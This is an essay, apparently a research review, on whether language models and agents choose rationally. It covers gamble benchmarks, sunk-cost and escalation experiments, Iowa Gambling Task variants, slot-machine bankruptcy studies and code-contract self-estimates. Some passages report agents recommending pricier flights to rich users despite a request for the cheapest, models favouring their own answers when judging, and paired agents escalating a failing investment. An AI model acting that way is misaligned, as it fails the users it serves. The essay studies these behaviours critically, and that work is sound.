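Passing doesn't show that any reasoning took place, either. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that a worm picks its food as if maximising utility, and warns that such consistency neither requires nor demonstrates reasoning. GPT's scores from 2023 show only that a model can make a series of similar budget choices without contradicting itself, which most people don't manage. They don't show whether its choices would stay consistent if the format changed, or whether the choices are any good.

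### A broader set of tests

In *Rationality Check!*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a much wider range of tests. They gave questionnaires, puzzles and games from six fields to 20 models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4o, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2.5, and compared the scores with published human results. The more advanced models did better than people on many of the reasoning tests and resisted most of the decision-making biases. Most models did worse than people at game theory.

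Wording can greatly affect how well models solve a logic puzzle. In one puzzle, four cards each have a person's drink on one side and their age on the other. The visible sides read "Drinking beer", "Drinking coke", "22 years of age" and "16 years of age", and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18. The solver has to pick the cards that could reveal a violation, which are "Drinking beer" and "16 years of age". GPT-4o and Qwen-32B got full marks on this version but only 0.33 on an abstract version. People also did worse on the abstract version, scoring 0.19 compared with 0.44 on the drinking version. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 and V3 got full marks on both.

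These puzzles are decades old, so the models may have seen them in training. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by changing names and numbers in three of the tests. One classic question describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and asks when it covered half the lake. They changed 48 to 24. GPT-4o scored 0.882 on both the original and altered questions, and most other models' scores changed little. They concluded that contamination had no significant effect. But a model that has read many explanations of the lily pad question only needs to remember "one day earlier", which works for any number, so the check is better at ruling out memorised answers than memorised methods.

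The scoring is also debatable. In one game, two players choose between cooperating and defecting for ten rounds. Each gets 40 points a round if both cooperate and 25 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 50. Under standard theory, a rational player defects in every round, because defecting earns more in the last round whatever the other player does, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. The benchmark therefore uses the rate of defection as the rationality score. Two models that always cooperated would get a rationality score of zero, even though each would earn 400 points instead of the 250 they would earn by always defecting.

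The economics tests have a similar problem. One scale counts a low appetite for risk as rational. Another offers an even chance of winning $80 or losing $50, and counts it as less rational to turn the gamble down out of loss aversion. A cautious model would score higher on the first and lower on the second. Neither caution nor willingness to take risks is incoherent, so an average over such tests is weak evidence about whether a model has one stable set of preferences.

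### Stated odds and past results

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. In the cognitive-science part of *Rationality Check!*, these models had no consistent advantage over ordinary chat models. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.75, slightly below the chat model DeepSeek-V3 at 0.79, while the reasoning model o1 scored 0.77 and the chat model GPT-4o scored 0.68. People averaged 0.58.

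On choices between gambles the difference is much clearer. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles:

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

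They varied how they presented the gambles. Each pair also appeared as losses, and in both orders. They asked for no explanation, one sentence, or a brief mathematical justification. They either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. This made 324 questions, and they asked each model every question ten times. They compared the answers with the choices of an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff.

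The models fell into two groups. Among the leading commercial models, the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations with the ideal chooser of between 0.86 and 1. Those that Ge and colleagues call conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were all below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the ideal. Neither group behaved much like people. The closest match was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose choices had a correlation of 0.42 with people's.

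The comparison counts even consistent risk aversion as a departure, so a low correlation doesn't prove irrationality. The effect of order is much stronger evidence, because no sensible utility function for money depends on which gamble is listed first. Swapping the two options changed the conversational models' choices a great deal but hardly affected the reasoning models. The conversational models also reacted more than people did to whether a gamble was presented as a gain or a loss.

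All the models moved further from the ideal chooser when a list of past payoffs replaced the stated odds, whereas people moved closer to it. The models' shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Most of the smaller open-weight reasoning models also shifted sharply.

Choosing from a list of payoffs is harder partly because the list contains less information than the odds do. In the first pair, 20 draws from each option would favour the worse gamble almost half the time. Limits on input length don't explain the gap, because many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, and even 100 take up only a small fraction of the text these models can read at once.

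This result matters for agents because they rarely see stated odds. The agent that cannot match an invoice, for example, must estimate its next search's chance of success from the ten failed searches in its context. A model that picks the better gamble when the prompt gives percentages may still be poor at making such estimates.

Ge and colleagues investigated why conversational and reasoning models choose differently by comparing open-weight models from the same family. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. They also fitted a model of risky choice to the answers and found that most of the leading models had similar attitudes to risk when the prompt stated the odds. The two groups differed mainly in how reliably they picked the option that had the higher value under the fitted model. GPT-4.1's choices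 between losses were close to random. Much of the apparent strangeness in the conversational models' preferences may therefore be noise.

Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the ideal chooser, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them further away again. The researchers suggest that a conversational model asked for mathematics may just produce more words.

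Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for a general claim about rationality. They also suit models trained in mathematics, since the "right" answer comes from multiplying two numbers. This probably explains why the reasoning models stand out here but not in *Rationality Check!*, whose cognitive tests include self-descriptions and a test of the illusion of control (overestimating one's control over events). DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and o1 all scored zero on the illusion-of-control test, compared with 0.59 for people.

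### Measuring lost utility

Choosing consistently is only part of the rational ideal, because an agent must also get as much value as it can. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, propose a measure of the shortfall that they call rational value risk:

risk = expected utility of the best possible strategy − expected utility of the model's own strategy.

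The aim is to distinguish a model that has learned the wrong values from one that has learned the right values but still gives answers that serve them badly.

The study collected 64 answers per question. On mathematics and coding problems, a correct answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the best possible strategy is always correct, so the risk equals the error rate. Qwen2.5-72B had an error rate of 0.042 on the school-level problems of GSM8K, 0.062 on the harder MATH set, 0.270 on the coding test HumanEval and 0.885 on recent competition problems from MathArena. On MathArena, the error rate was 0.510 for GPT-5.2 and 0.431 for GPT-5.5.

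Open-ended conversation has no answer key, so Qian and He used a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in place of the best possible strategy and had a model judge the answers. The choice of judge made a large difference. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.402 according to an outside judge but only 0.122 when it was the judge. Qian and He suspect that models favour their own answers.

Further training reduced the losses of the model Tülu-3-8B on MATH but not on MathArena. After learning to imitate example answers, the model lost 0.724 on MATH. A second stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, cut this to 0.361, and a third, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, cut it to 0.342. On MathArena it lost about 0.99 at every stage.

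The definition compares a model with the best strategy that any setting of its internal parameters could produce, so it counts everything the model hasn't learned as irrationality. This is too broad, because a student who fails an olympiad problem may not be irrational but just not know how to solve it.

The voting experiments are better evidence for Qian and He's thesis. Qian and He had the same model answer a question several times and took the most common answer. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.451 with two votes and 0.212 with 32. The model had no further training in between, so a large part of its losses came from failing to use abilities it already had. Longer reasoning also reduced losses, but the gains shrank as the limit rose. Tülu-3-8B's losses on GSM8K fell from 0.858 with no room to reason to 0.152 with 256 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), but only to 0.123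 with 2,048.

Temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely next word, also affected at least one model. Llama-3.1-8B's losses on MATH rose from 0.344 to 0.530 as the temperature went from 0 to 1. Qian and He conclude that rationality is insensitive to temperature, which fits their other two small models but not this one.

Thirty-two votes also take about 32 times as much computation as one answer, so by the standard of bounded rationality a single answer may still be sensible when the stakes are low.

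### Shopping for somebody else

All these experiments use hypothetical stakes, but that matters less for a model than for a person, because a model encounters both real and imaginary money as text. In deployment, the rest of the context is different and can include emails, search results and a user's profile. An agent that buys things must also serve its user's preferences.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested how personal information affects what agents recommend. The study used 32 invented users, all named Alex, one for each combination of five traits: rich or poor, senior or junior job, healthy or chronically ill, settled or disrupted life, and expensive or cheap neighbourhood. Each Alex made the same kind of request, such as for a flight to Chicago for a meeting. The agent could look up a profile or read the user's emails, and then recommended five options from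 a fixed list of 200. Flight prices ranged from $91 to $883. The researchers ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models, covering flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes in computer science.

Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to richer users. The table gives the average difference for six of the models when the agent could look up the full profile.

| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month |
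|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 |

Most of the difference came from recommendations to rich users. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, the models recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more for rich users and $51 less for poor users.

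An agent that recommends more expensive options to richer users may still be coherent. It may consistently recommend what people with a given income usually buy, and a rich traveller may well want the better seat. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the more expensive recommendations left those users worse off.

Requests for the cheapest flight are a fairer test, because the user has specified that price should decide the choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, so these two mostly did as the user asked. The models' responses rarely mentioned weighing anything against price.

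A maximum price in dollars worked better than words like "cheapest", bringing the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the models may read "cheapest" as "cheapest for someone like this user", whereas a number is unambiguous. This fits the earlier point that an explicit cost in the instructions influences an agent more reliably than a disposition learned in training.

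The effect of hiding information depended on which information was hidden. Blocking the financial part of the profile cut the gap in flight prices to $20 or less, but blocking employment raised Claude Opus 4.8's insurance gap from $284 to $317. With no profile at all, the agents inferred wealth from emails, and reading fewer emails could widen the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of $248 on flights after opening two emails and $59 with the full inbox, though the user's finances were the same in both cases. The researchers think that agents tend to open financial emails first and that later emails dilute their influence.

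GPT-5-nano and Qwen3.5-2B look equally fair when choosing flights, but for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials, while GPT-5-nano found the information but didn't act on it. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that outcome-based scores routinely hide such differences, and that researchers should change an agent's surroundings and observe how its actions respond. A natural next test would be to put the financial details in the prompt. Qwen3.5-2B might then start to favour more expensive flights, while GPT-5-nano probably would not.

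The order in which offers arrive can also sway an agent. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where agents acting for customers deal with agents acting for businesses. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that making a better offer did. Simon argued that taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible when searching takes a lot of effort. This is much harder to justify when the other offers are already in the agent's context, because comparing them takes almost no effort.

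Allouah and colleagues found a similar effect in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), where moving products around a mock shopping page was enough to change which ones the agents bought. A change like this, which steers a choice without removing any option, is called a nudge. Reusens and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which language models were more susceptible to nudges than people were.

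These weaknesses matter more in a market than in a laboratory because sellers have a reason to look for them. A seller who learns that an agent favours the first offer can reply faster instead of cutting the price. But the advantage may not last. Reusens and colleagues also report Allouah's finding that agents tend to concentrate their purchases on a few products, and that a model update can substantially change which ones.

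## Experiments on losses: when do models abandon a failing course?

An agent can choose consistently between gambles and still fail to quit when it should. Decades of psychological research on the role of feeling in human decisions give only partial support to the common assumption that people stop because losing hurts. If that assumption is right, a language model, which has no body to hurt, might carry on despite its losses.

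### Do people need feelings to quit?

In the 1990s, the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily reactions help people make good decisions. When something goes badly, the body responds, for example with a faster pulse or sweaty palms. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, the brain stores the link between the situation and the reaction, and recalls it when a similar situation comes up. *Unconscious knowledge* describes this as the scientific version of a "gut feeling". Under the hypothesis, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain, learns these links. The body doesn't have to react again each time, because the brain can proceed as if it had.

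Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game now called the Iowa Gambling Task. The player starts with $2,000 of play money and repeatedly takes a card from one of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent | −$250 |
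| B | $100 | Rare but very large | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent but small | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rare and moderate | +$250 |

Healthy players usually start with decks A and B, then move to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to A and B. In a later version, the team measured how much players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with it, while the patients did not. Some patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose them.

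In 2004, the psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected that healthy players consciously know which decks are bad. The Iowa group had asked players what they knew about the game and how they felt about it, two open questions reproduced in *Emotion-based learning*. Maia and McClelland thought these questions too vague to reveal what players had learned. In their own questionnaire, described in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, they asked players to rate each deck, give reasons, and estimate its average result and the number of losses to expect in ten cards. They concluded that players learn enough early in the game to choose well without help from an unconscious signal.

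Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured players' sweat and asked them about the decks after every ten cards to see whether knowledge or bodily reactions came before better choices. Players' choices improved after they knew about the decks, but the improvement did not follow a difference in their bodily reactions. In *Performance Under Stress*, unstressed players knew enough to choose well after the first block of cards, while stressed players did not. The same paper cautions that asking people to rate the decks at regular intervals may make them think harder than they otherwise would.

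Defenders of the hypothesis reply that somatic markers need not be unconscious or replace reasoning, according to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*. This is a fair reply, but it makes the game a poor test, because a feeling and knowledge that arrive together would have the same effect on the player's choice. The patients are better evidence for Damasio, since some had the knowledge and ignored it. But their brain damage may have made it hard to switch away from anything that paid well at first, as decks A and B do.

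### When losses make people invest more

In the card game, a bad feeling about a deck pushes the player towards a better one. In 1976, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw showed that responsibility for a loss can instead lead people to commit more to the failing choice. His participants played executives splitting research money between two divisions of a company. They gave the most to a division when they had chosen it themselves and it had then done badly, which was also when they had the most reason to feel the loss.

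Money already spent can have this effect even without personal blame. In a 1985 experiment, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline company that could spend $1 million to develop a plane that radar can't detect, when a competitor was already selling a better one. 85% said they would finish the project if the company had already spent $9 million on it, but 17% said they would put the $1 million into such a plane if the company had spent nothing.

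Feeling a loss therefore doesn't reliably make people stop. A card player who dreads another penalty can switch decks, but dread of having wasted $9 million may lead a manager to spend another million rather than admit the waste.

### Staw's experiment with a language model

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted Staw's design for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and ran 6,500 trials. In 1,000 of them, the model played an executive who put $10 million into one of two divisions. According to the prompt, senior management was watching and the executive's job depended on good judgement. Five years later in the story, the model had to divide a further $20 million between the divisions. In another 1,000 trials, it played a new executive whose predecessor had made the first investment. The table shows the average amount allocated to the division that had received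 the original $10 million.

| Who chose the division | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

The model gave slightly less money to its own failed choice than to one it had inherited, which is the opposite of Staw's result, and it never gave its own failed choice more than $8 million. The difference of $0.53 million is small compared with the effect of good or bad results, which was roughly $9 million to $10 million.

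The comparison measures the effect of responsibility, not of sunk cost, because the company had already spent $10 million in every trial. A test of sunk cost would need some trials in which the company had spent nothing.

Barkett and colleagues also had the model advise a vice-president who proposed either reinvesting in the same division or switching. After bad results, the model never supported reinvesting and supported switching only 12.6% of the time, so it rejected almost every plan. After good results, it supported switching away from the successful division in 85.8% of trials, which is hard to reconcile with the $14 million it gave successful divisions when it made the decision itself. The paper's overall figure of 26% support for "escalation" also counts approvals of plans to switch. These problems make this part of the study weak evidence for any conclusion.

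### Two agents and a shared decision

In another 500 trials, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding what to do about a failed investment they had made. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one was a vice-president with the final say and the other an assistant, and in 99.2% when they were peers deciding jointly. Barkett and colleagues take this as a warning that agents working towards a consensus may reinforce a bad decision instead of correcting it.

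The finding is important if it holds up, because developers often add a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes. However, some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It lists the average share of money going to the consumer products division as 0.462 under the hierarchy, 0.992 between peers and 0.487 overall, but the two groups are almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73. The two group averages are also identical to the groups' escalation rates, so they are probably a copying error, and it is unclear how much money the agents put into the failing division.

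The jump from the single-agent result is also surprisingly large. When the model decided alone, it never gave its own failed choice more than 40% of the budget, but after a short conversation with a peer, it escalated almost every time. Barkett and colleagues suggest that reaching a consensus explains the jump, but they didn't test this, for example by having one agent argue for abandoning the failed choice.

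### An executive with stock options

The last 2,000 trials used a much more detailed story, in which the model played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for over two decades. That division was now declining while a rival division gained momentum. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay, held stock options that depended on the declining division, and risked losing both job and reputation. Asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95%, or about $34.5 million.

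The stock options make this result hard to interpret because they give the executive a selfish reason to continue. Suppose each $1 million invested adds $0.8 million to the value of the declining division or $1.2 million to the value of the rival division, and the options pay the executive 1% of any increase in the declining division's value. Moving $10 million from the rival to the declining division then costs the company $4 million but earns the executive $80,000. An executive who cared only about their own income would move the money even if they had just received the options and had never invested in the division before. Economists call this conflict between an employee's interests and the employer's an agency problem, and it can occur without sunk-cost bias.

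A simple control would keep the executive's history the same but make the options depend on the rival division. If the model then favored the rival division, it would be acting out self-interest, but if it still favored the old one, the case for escalation would be much stronger. Barkett and colleagues had no control group for this study and compared the result with an even split instead. An even split isn't a neutral baseline, since the same model gave a failing division only about a quarter of the budget in the plainer version. The prompt also asked the model to weigh its choice as a leader confronting sunk costs, so the model may have recognized what kind of story this was.

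The 2,000 trials provide less evidence than they appear to, because they all repeat one prompt. They precisely measure only how one model responds to one story. The 25th percentile and the median of the allocations are both 64.61%, and the 75th percentile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so the model must have given these two exact answers very often.

The study does show that a few lines of biography can change a model's decision, and developers routinely write such lines to give agents a role. An instruction that begins "you have led this project from the start" might change an agent's decisions in ways the developer didn't intend.

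### No sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B

Other tests of models acting alone have found little or no escalation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, comparing pairs of questions that differed only in the part meant to trigger the bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment, compared with 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number mentioned in the question. On average, the models strongly showed the reverse of the disposition effect, which leads human investors to hold losing shares and sell winning ones.

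Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. He measured how much more often the model continued a project when the prompt mentioned an earlier investment. In people, the difference is about 35 percentage points. Bose collected 160 answers for each of 12 versions of the test. Some used a textbook scenario and others an invented project. Some told the model which bias he was studying, and some added a sentence making it agreeable or skeptical. The effect was exactly zero in nine versions and less than two points in the other three.

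gpt-oss-120B can imitate a famous human bias under some conditions. Bose also ran a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the subject answers. The model never followed the group when the prompt presented this as a routine task, but it did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, sometimes stating the right answer before overriding it. Naming the sunk-cost experiment in the prompt had no such effect.

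But the sunk-cost prompts made the right choice very easy, because they stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. Suppose a model mistakenly adds $36 to the value of finishing a task because it has already spent $36. If abandoning the task is better by $100, the model will still abandon it, and the experiment will not detect the bias. The bias would change the model's choice only if abandoning were better by less than $36.

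Bose's result is still informative, because people can fail tests that are nearly as easy. Many of Arkes and Blumer's participants wanted to finish the plane even though a better one was already on sale. The result shows that gpt-oss-120B abandons a plainly bad project, but not what it would do if it had to work out for itself that the project was bad.

### The card game with a written history

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 120 people a version of the Iowa Gambling Task. They replaced the decks with treasure chests and changed the payoffs so that the models could not simply recall the original game. All five models did significantly better than the people over 80 rounds.

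The table shows how often the players chose a good deck in the last ten rounds. It also gives their typical loss aversion, which Li and colleagues estimated by fitting a learning model to the choices. A loss aversion of 2 means that a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size.

| Player | Good decks, last ten rounds | Fitted loss aversion (median) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.8% | 0.59 |
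| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.2% | 1.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.5% | 1.21 |
| o4-mini | 95.6% | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 1.87 |

In their choices, most of the models gave losses more weight than people did, even though they have no palms to sweat.

The models also had an advantage in memory. Before every choice, the prompt listed the gain and any penalty from each past round, whereas people saw one result at a time and had to remember the rest. The fitted parameters reflect this difference. Each round, the learning model multiplies a deck's previous score by a number between 0 and 1 before adding any new result. This number averaged about 0.71 for people, so an outcome from ten rounds ago kept about 3% of its original weight (0.71¹⁰). For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.978, so the outcome kept about 80%.

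Li and colleagues also told all players that some chests were worse than others and that they could still win by avoiding the worst ones. With this hint and the full record, a player can avoid a bad chest mostly by reading the information provided. The result shows that an agent can learn to avoid losses without bodily feelings, but it has no bearing on Damasio's claim about people.

The models behaved less sensibly in another game from the same study. Players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, guessed the colour of the box that hid a coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of their points. People bet more as the odds improved, but the models adjusted their bets much less. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whether the odds were six to four or nine to one.

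Betting the maximum gives the highest average score, so by that standard the two models were close to optimal. But the high average comes from a few runs with very large winnings. A player who bets 95% twice, winning once and losing once, goes from 100 points to 9.75. The game limited the damage by resetting the score every eight rounds, but a company's bank balance does not reset. Li and colleagues note that in people, failing to adjust bets to the odds is associated with addiction and depression.

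The study's third game had a hidden rule for matching cards, which changed without warning after eight correct answers. For four of the five models, more mistakes came from sticking to the old rule than from answering at random, while the reverse was true for people. Even a perfect player will usually make one mistake of the first kind after each change, so this pattern doesn't necessarily show stubbornness. The same four models also got more answers right than people did.

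### Models at a slot machine

None of these games let the player quit. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models that option in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* They call a model's behaviour "addiction-like" when it fits clinical descriptions of problem gambling, such as raising bets after a loss. They do not claim that a model feels a craving.

Each game began with $100. A bet had a 30% chance of returning three times the stake, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average. The model could quit at any time, and quitting before the first bet had the highest expected value. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet anything from $5 to $100.

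When bets were fixed at $10, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When models chose their own bets, the range rose to between 5% and 72%, with Llama-3.1-8B going from 0.4% to 72.3%. After a loss, models that could choose their bets raised the share of their balance at risk by 58% on average. The share also rose by 10% with fixed bets, but only because $10 is a larger part of $90 than of $100.

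Part of the increase in bankruptcies could come from the larger bets the flexible rule allowed. Lee and colleagues therefore set the same maximum bet for both rules. The flexible rule let the model bet any amount up to the maximum, while the other rule required it to bet the maximum each time. Averaged over three commercial models, bankruptcy was still 7 to 45 percentage points more common under the flexible rule. GPT-4o-mini's average bet stayed below about $20 even when the maximum was $70. It mostly went bankrupt by making many moderate bets and not quitting.

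A further test on Llama-3.1-8B added one freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% |
| Model picks one stake of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| Model picks a new stake of up to $70 each round | 85% |
| Model picks a new stake of up to its whole balance each round | 80% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from being able to choose a new stake after a loss. This is plausible, but part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that a flexible stake makes it easier to start and continue playing, regardless of any urge to win back losses. A player who loses a fixed $70 stake has $30 left and cannot bet again, whereas a player with a flexible stake can continue by betting $5. Models also often declined to start when the stake was fixed. In a related comparison, Llama placed a bet in 56 of 100 fixed-stake games,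 and Gemma-2-9B in only 21.

In another game, models could leave safely or pick one of three gambles that all lost money on average. When the prompt asked them to set their own goal, about 36% of games ended in bankruptcy, compared with 19% when it didn't. Telling them to maximise their reward made no difference. With the goal prompt, models raised their target during play in almost half the games. A target can work as a stopping rule only if it stays fixed, and even a fixed target is a bad rule when every gamble loses money on average.

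Without the goal prompt, the models strongly preferred the gamble whose results varied least. This is odd, because a cautious player would have left and a thrill-seeker would have picked the gamble with the widest range. Perhaps the models treated playing as their task and tried to do it carefully. In the slot-machine experiment, explicitly telling the models to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and flexible betting in every model that showed a gap, which fits this explanation.

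Missing information also accounts for some of the losses, since half of the original slot-machine prompts left out the odds of winning. It can't account for all of them, because models still went broke in the matched-maximum test, where the prompts included the odds, though those prompts also asked models to set their own goal and raised the possibility of hidden patterns. All six models are small or fairly old, so their bankruptcy rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

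### Why the results diverge

| Experiment | What the prompt reveals | How to avoid further loss | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company investment, plain version | Recent results | Fund the other division | Cut funding for failures |
| Company investment, role-play | Long decline, plus personal stakes | Fund the other division | Gave the failing division 69% |
| Sunk-cost question | That abandoning is more cost-effective | Abandon the project | Abandoned it |
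| Iowa game | Every past gain and loss | Pick another deck | Avoided bad decks |
| Slot machine | Odds in half the prompts | Stop playing | Often went broke if free to choose bets |

The results differ partly because some prompts leave the model more to work out than others. Bose's prompts contain the answer, and Li and colleagues' prompts contain a full record from which a model can find it. In the slot-machine experiment, a model has to calculate that each bet loses 10% on average and then act on that, even if it has just won.

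The role-play gave the model a reason to continue that the plain version of the same investment task lacked. Both versions used o4-mini, so a difference between models can't explain the reversal. Models did differ in the slot-machine experiment, where bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72% across models under the same rules.

Whether a model abandons a losing position may also depend on how it can leave. In the Iowa game and the plain investment task, a model can avoid further losses by moving to a better option and continuing its task. At the slot machine, it has to end the task. Developers train models to complete what users ask for, so a model may find it easier to switch than to stop. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by giving models in the slot-machine game the option of a dull job that pays $1 a round. If models that wouldn't quit took the job, that would suggest they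 can recognise a bad bet but have trouble stopping. The invoice agent that can hand its work to a clerk is in a similar position.

### Feeling, stake and information

Someone who says that an AI agent has nothing to lose could mean that it lacks any of three things:

- **A feeling of loss.** Losing is unpleasant, and the unpleasantness affects the next choice.
- **A stake in the outcome.** The agent itself ends up better or worse off depending on the result.
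- **Information that it is losing.** The agent can see its failures and what they cost.

Seeing a loss, having to answer for it and feeling bad about it are easy to confuse because an employee usually does all three. A clerk who has spent $36 looking for one invoice sees the charge, may have to explain it to her manager, and feels embarrassed. An agent that searches for the same invoice and receives "no match" 12 times has a record of the failures but may have no information about the $36.

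Staw's participants presumably felt bad about their failed investments but still put in more money, so a bodily feeling of loss is not enough to make a person stop. Nor is it necessary for a model to change course, since the models in the Iowa game learned to avoid losses without bodily reactions to guide them.

Something inside a model could still act like a somatic marker. Lee and colleagues compared the internal states of Llama and Gemma before unusually bold bets with their states before unusually cautious ones. Adding the difference to a model's internal state made it bet a larger share of its balance, and removing it made the model bet less. As with the emotion-like patterns in Claude, this effect on behaviour doesn't prove that the models feel anything.

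None of these experiments gave a model a real stake. Barkett and colleagues only described one to o4-mini, in a prompt that mentioned an executive's job, divorce and stock options, and the model lost nothing when the division failed. The described stake made the model's decisions worse for the company because the executive profited from the wrong division. A real stake could do the same. Simulations that charge agents for their own thinking come closer to providing one, but whether that helps will depend on what the agent loses money for.

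Giving models information is the best-supported remedy. Models cut funding when they saw bad results, and avoided bad decks when they had a complete record. Learning from their own failed contracts is a harder test, because nobody points out the bad option. But the slot machine experiment shows that a model can see the odds and its balance and still keep betting. An invoice agent might likewise see a running total after each search and still not apply a stopping rule.

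## Tests on tasks with tools: do agents foresee failure, cost and harm?

When an agent writes code or operates a computer, its chance of success depends on its own ability, whereas in a slot-machine experiment the experimenter sets the odds. Researchers can therefore compare how often the agent expected to succeed with how often it did. These tests also help researchers identify what goes wrong when an agent decides whether to stop: its estimate of the chance of success, the value it places on success, the weight it gives to the resources another attempt would use, or the means it has of stopping.

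### Contracts for code

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* offered models contracts to write Python functions. A model earned $1 if its function passed every test and lost $1 if it failed any. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told the result. Each sequence had nine contracts, and the full history stayed in the context.

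The researchers ran 512 sequences of nine contracts, one for each possible arrangement of solvable and unsolvable tasks (2⁹ = 512). They filled them from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. For two models released later, they replaced the tasks that didn't fit. The true chance of success was therefore one half at every step.

A risk-neutral agent that believes it has a 0.8 chance of fulfilling each contract expects to earn 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60 per contract, so it accepts them all. Its actual chance is 0.5, so it earns 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = $0 per contract on average. Over a sequence of nine contracts, it expects $5.40 but on average earns nothing. An agent with perfect foresight would accept only the contracts it could fulfil and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered, or $4.50 per sequence.

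Accepting fewer contracts doesn't help if the agent picks them at random. If it accepts a share *s* of the tasks it can solve and a share *f* of those it can't, its average profit per contract offered is (*s* − *f*)/2 dollars. An agent that accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 85% of the others earns 5 cents. If it applied a stricter cut-off to the same estimates, it might accept 70% and 30%, and earn 20 cents.

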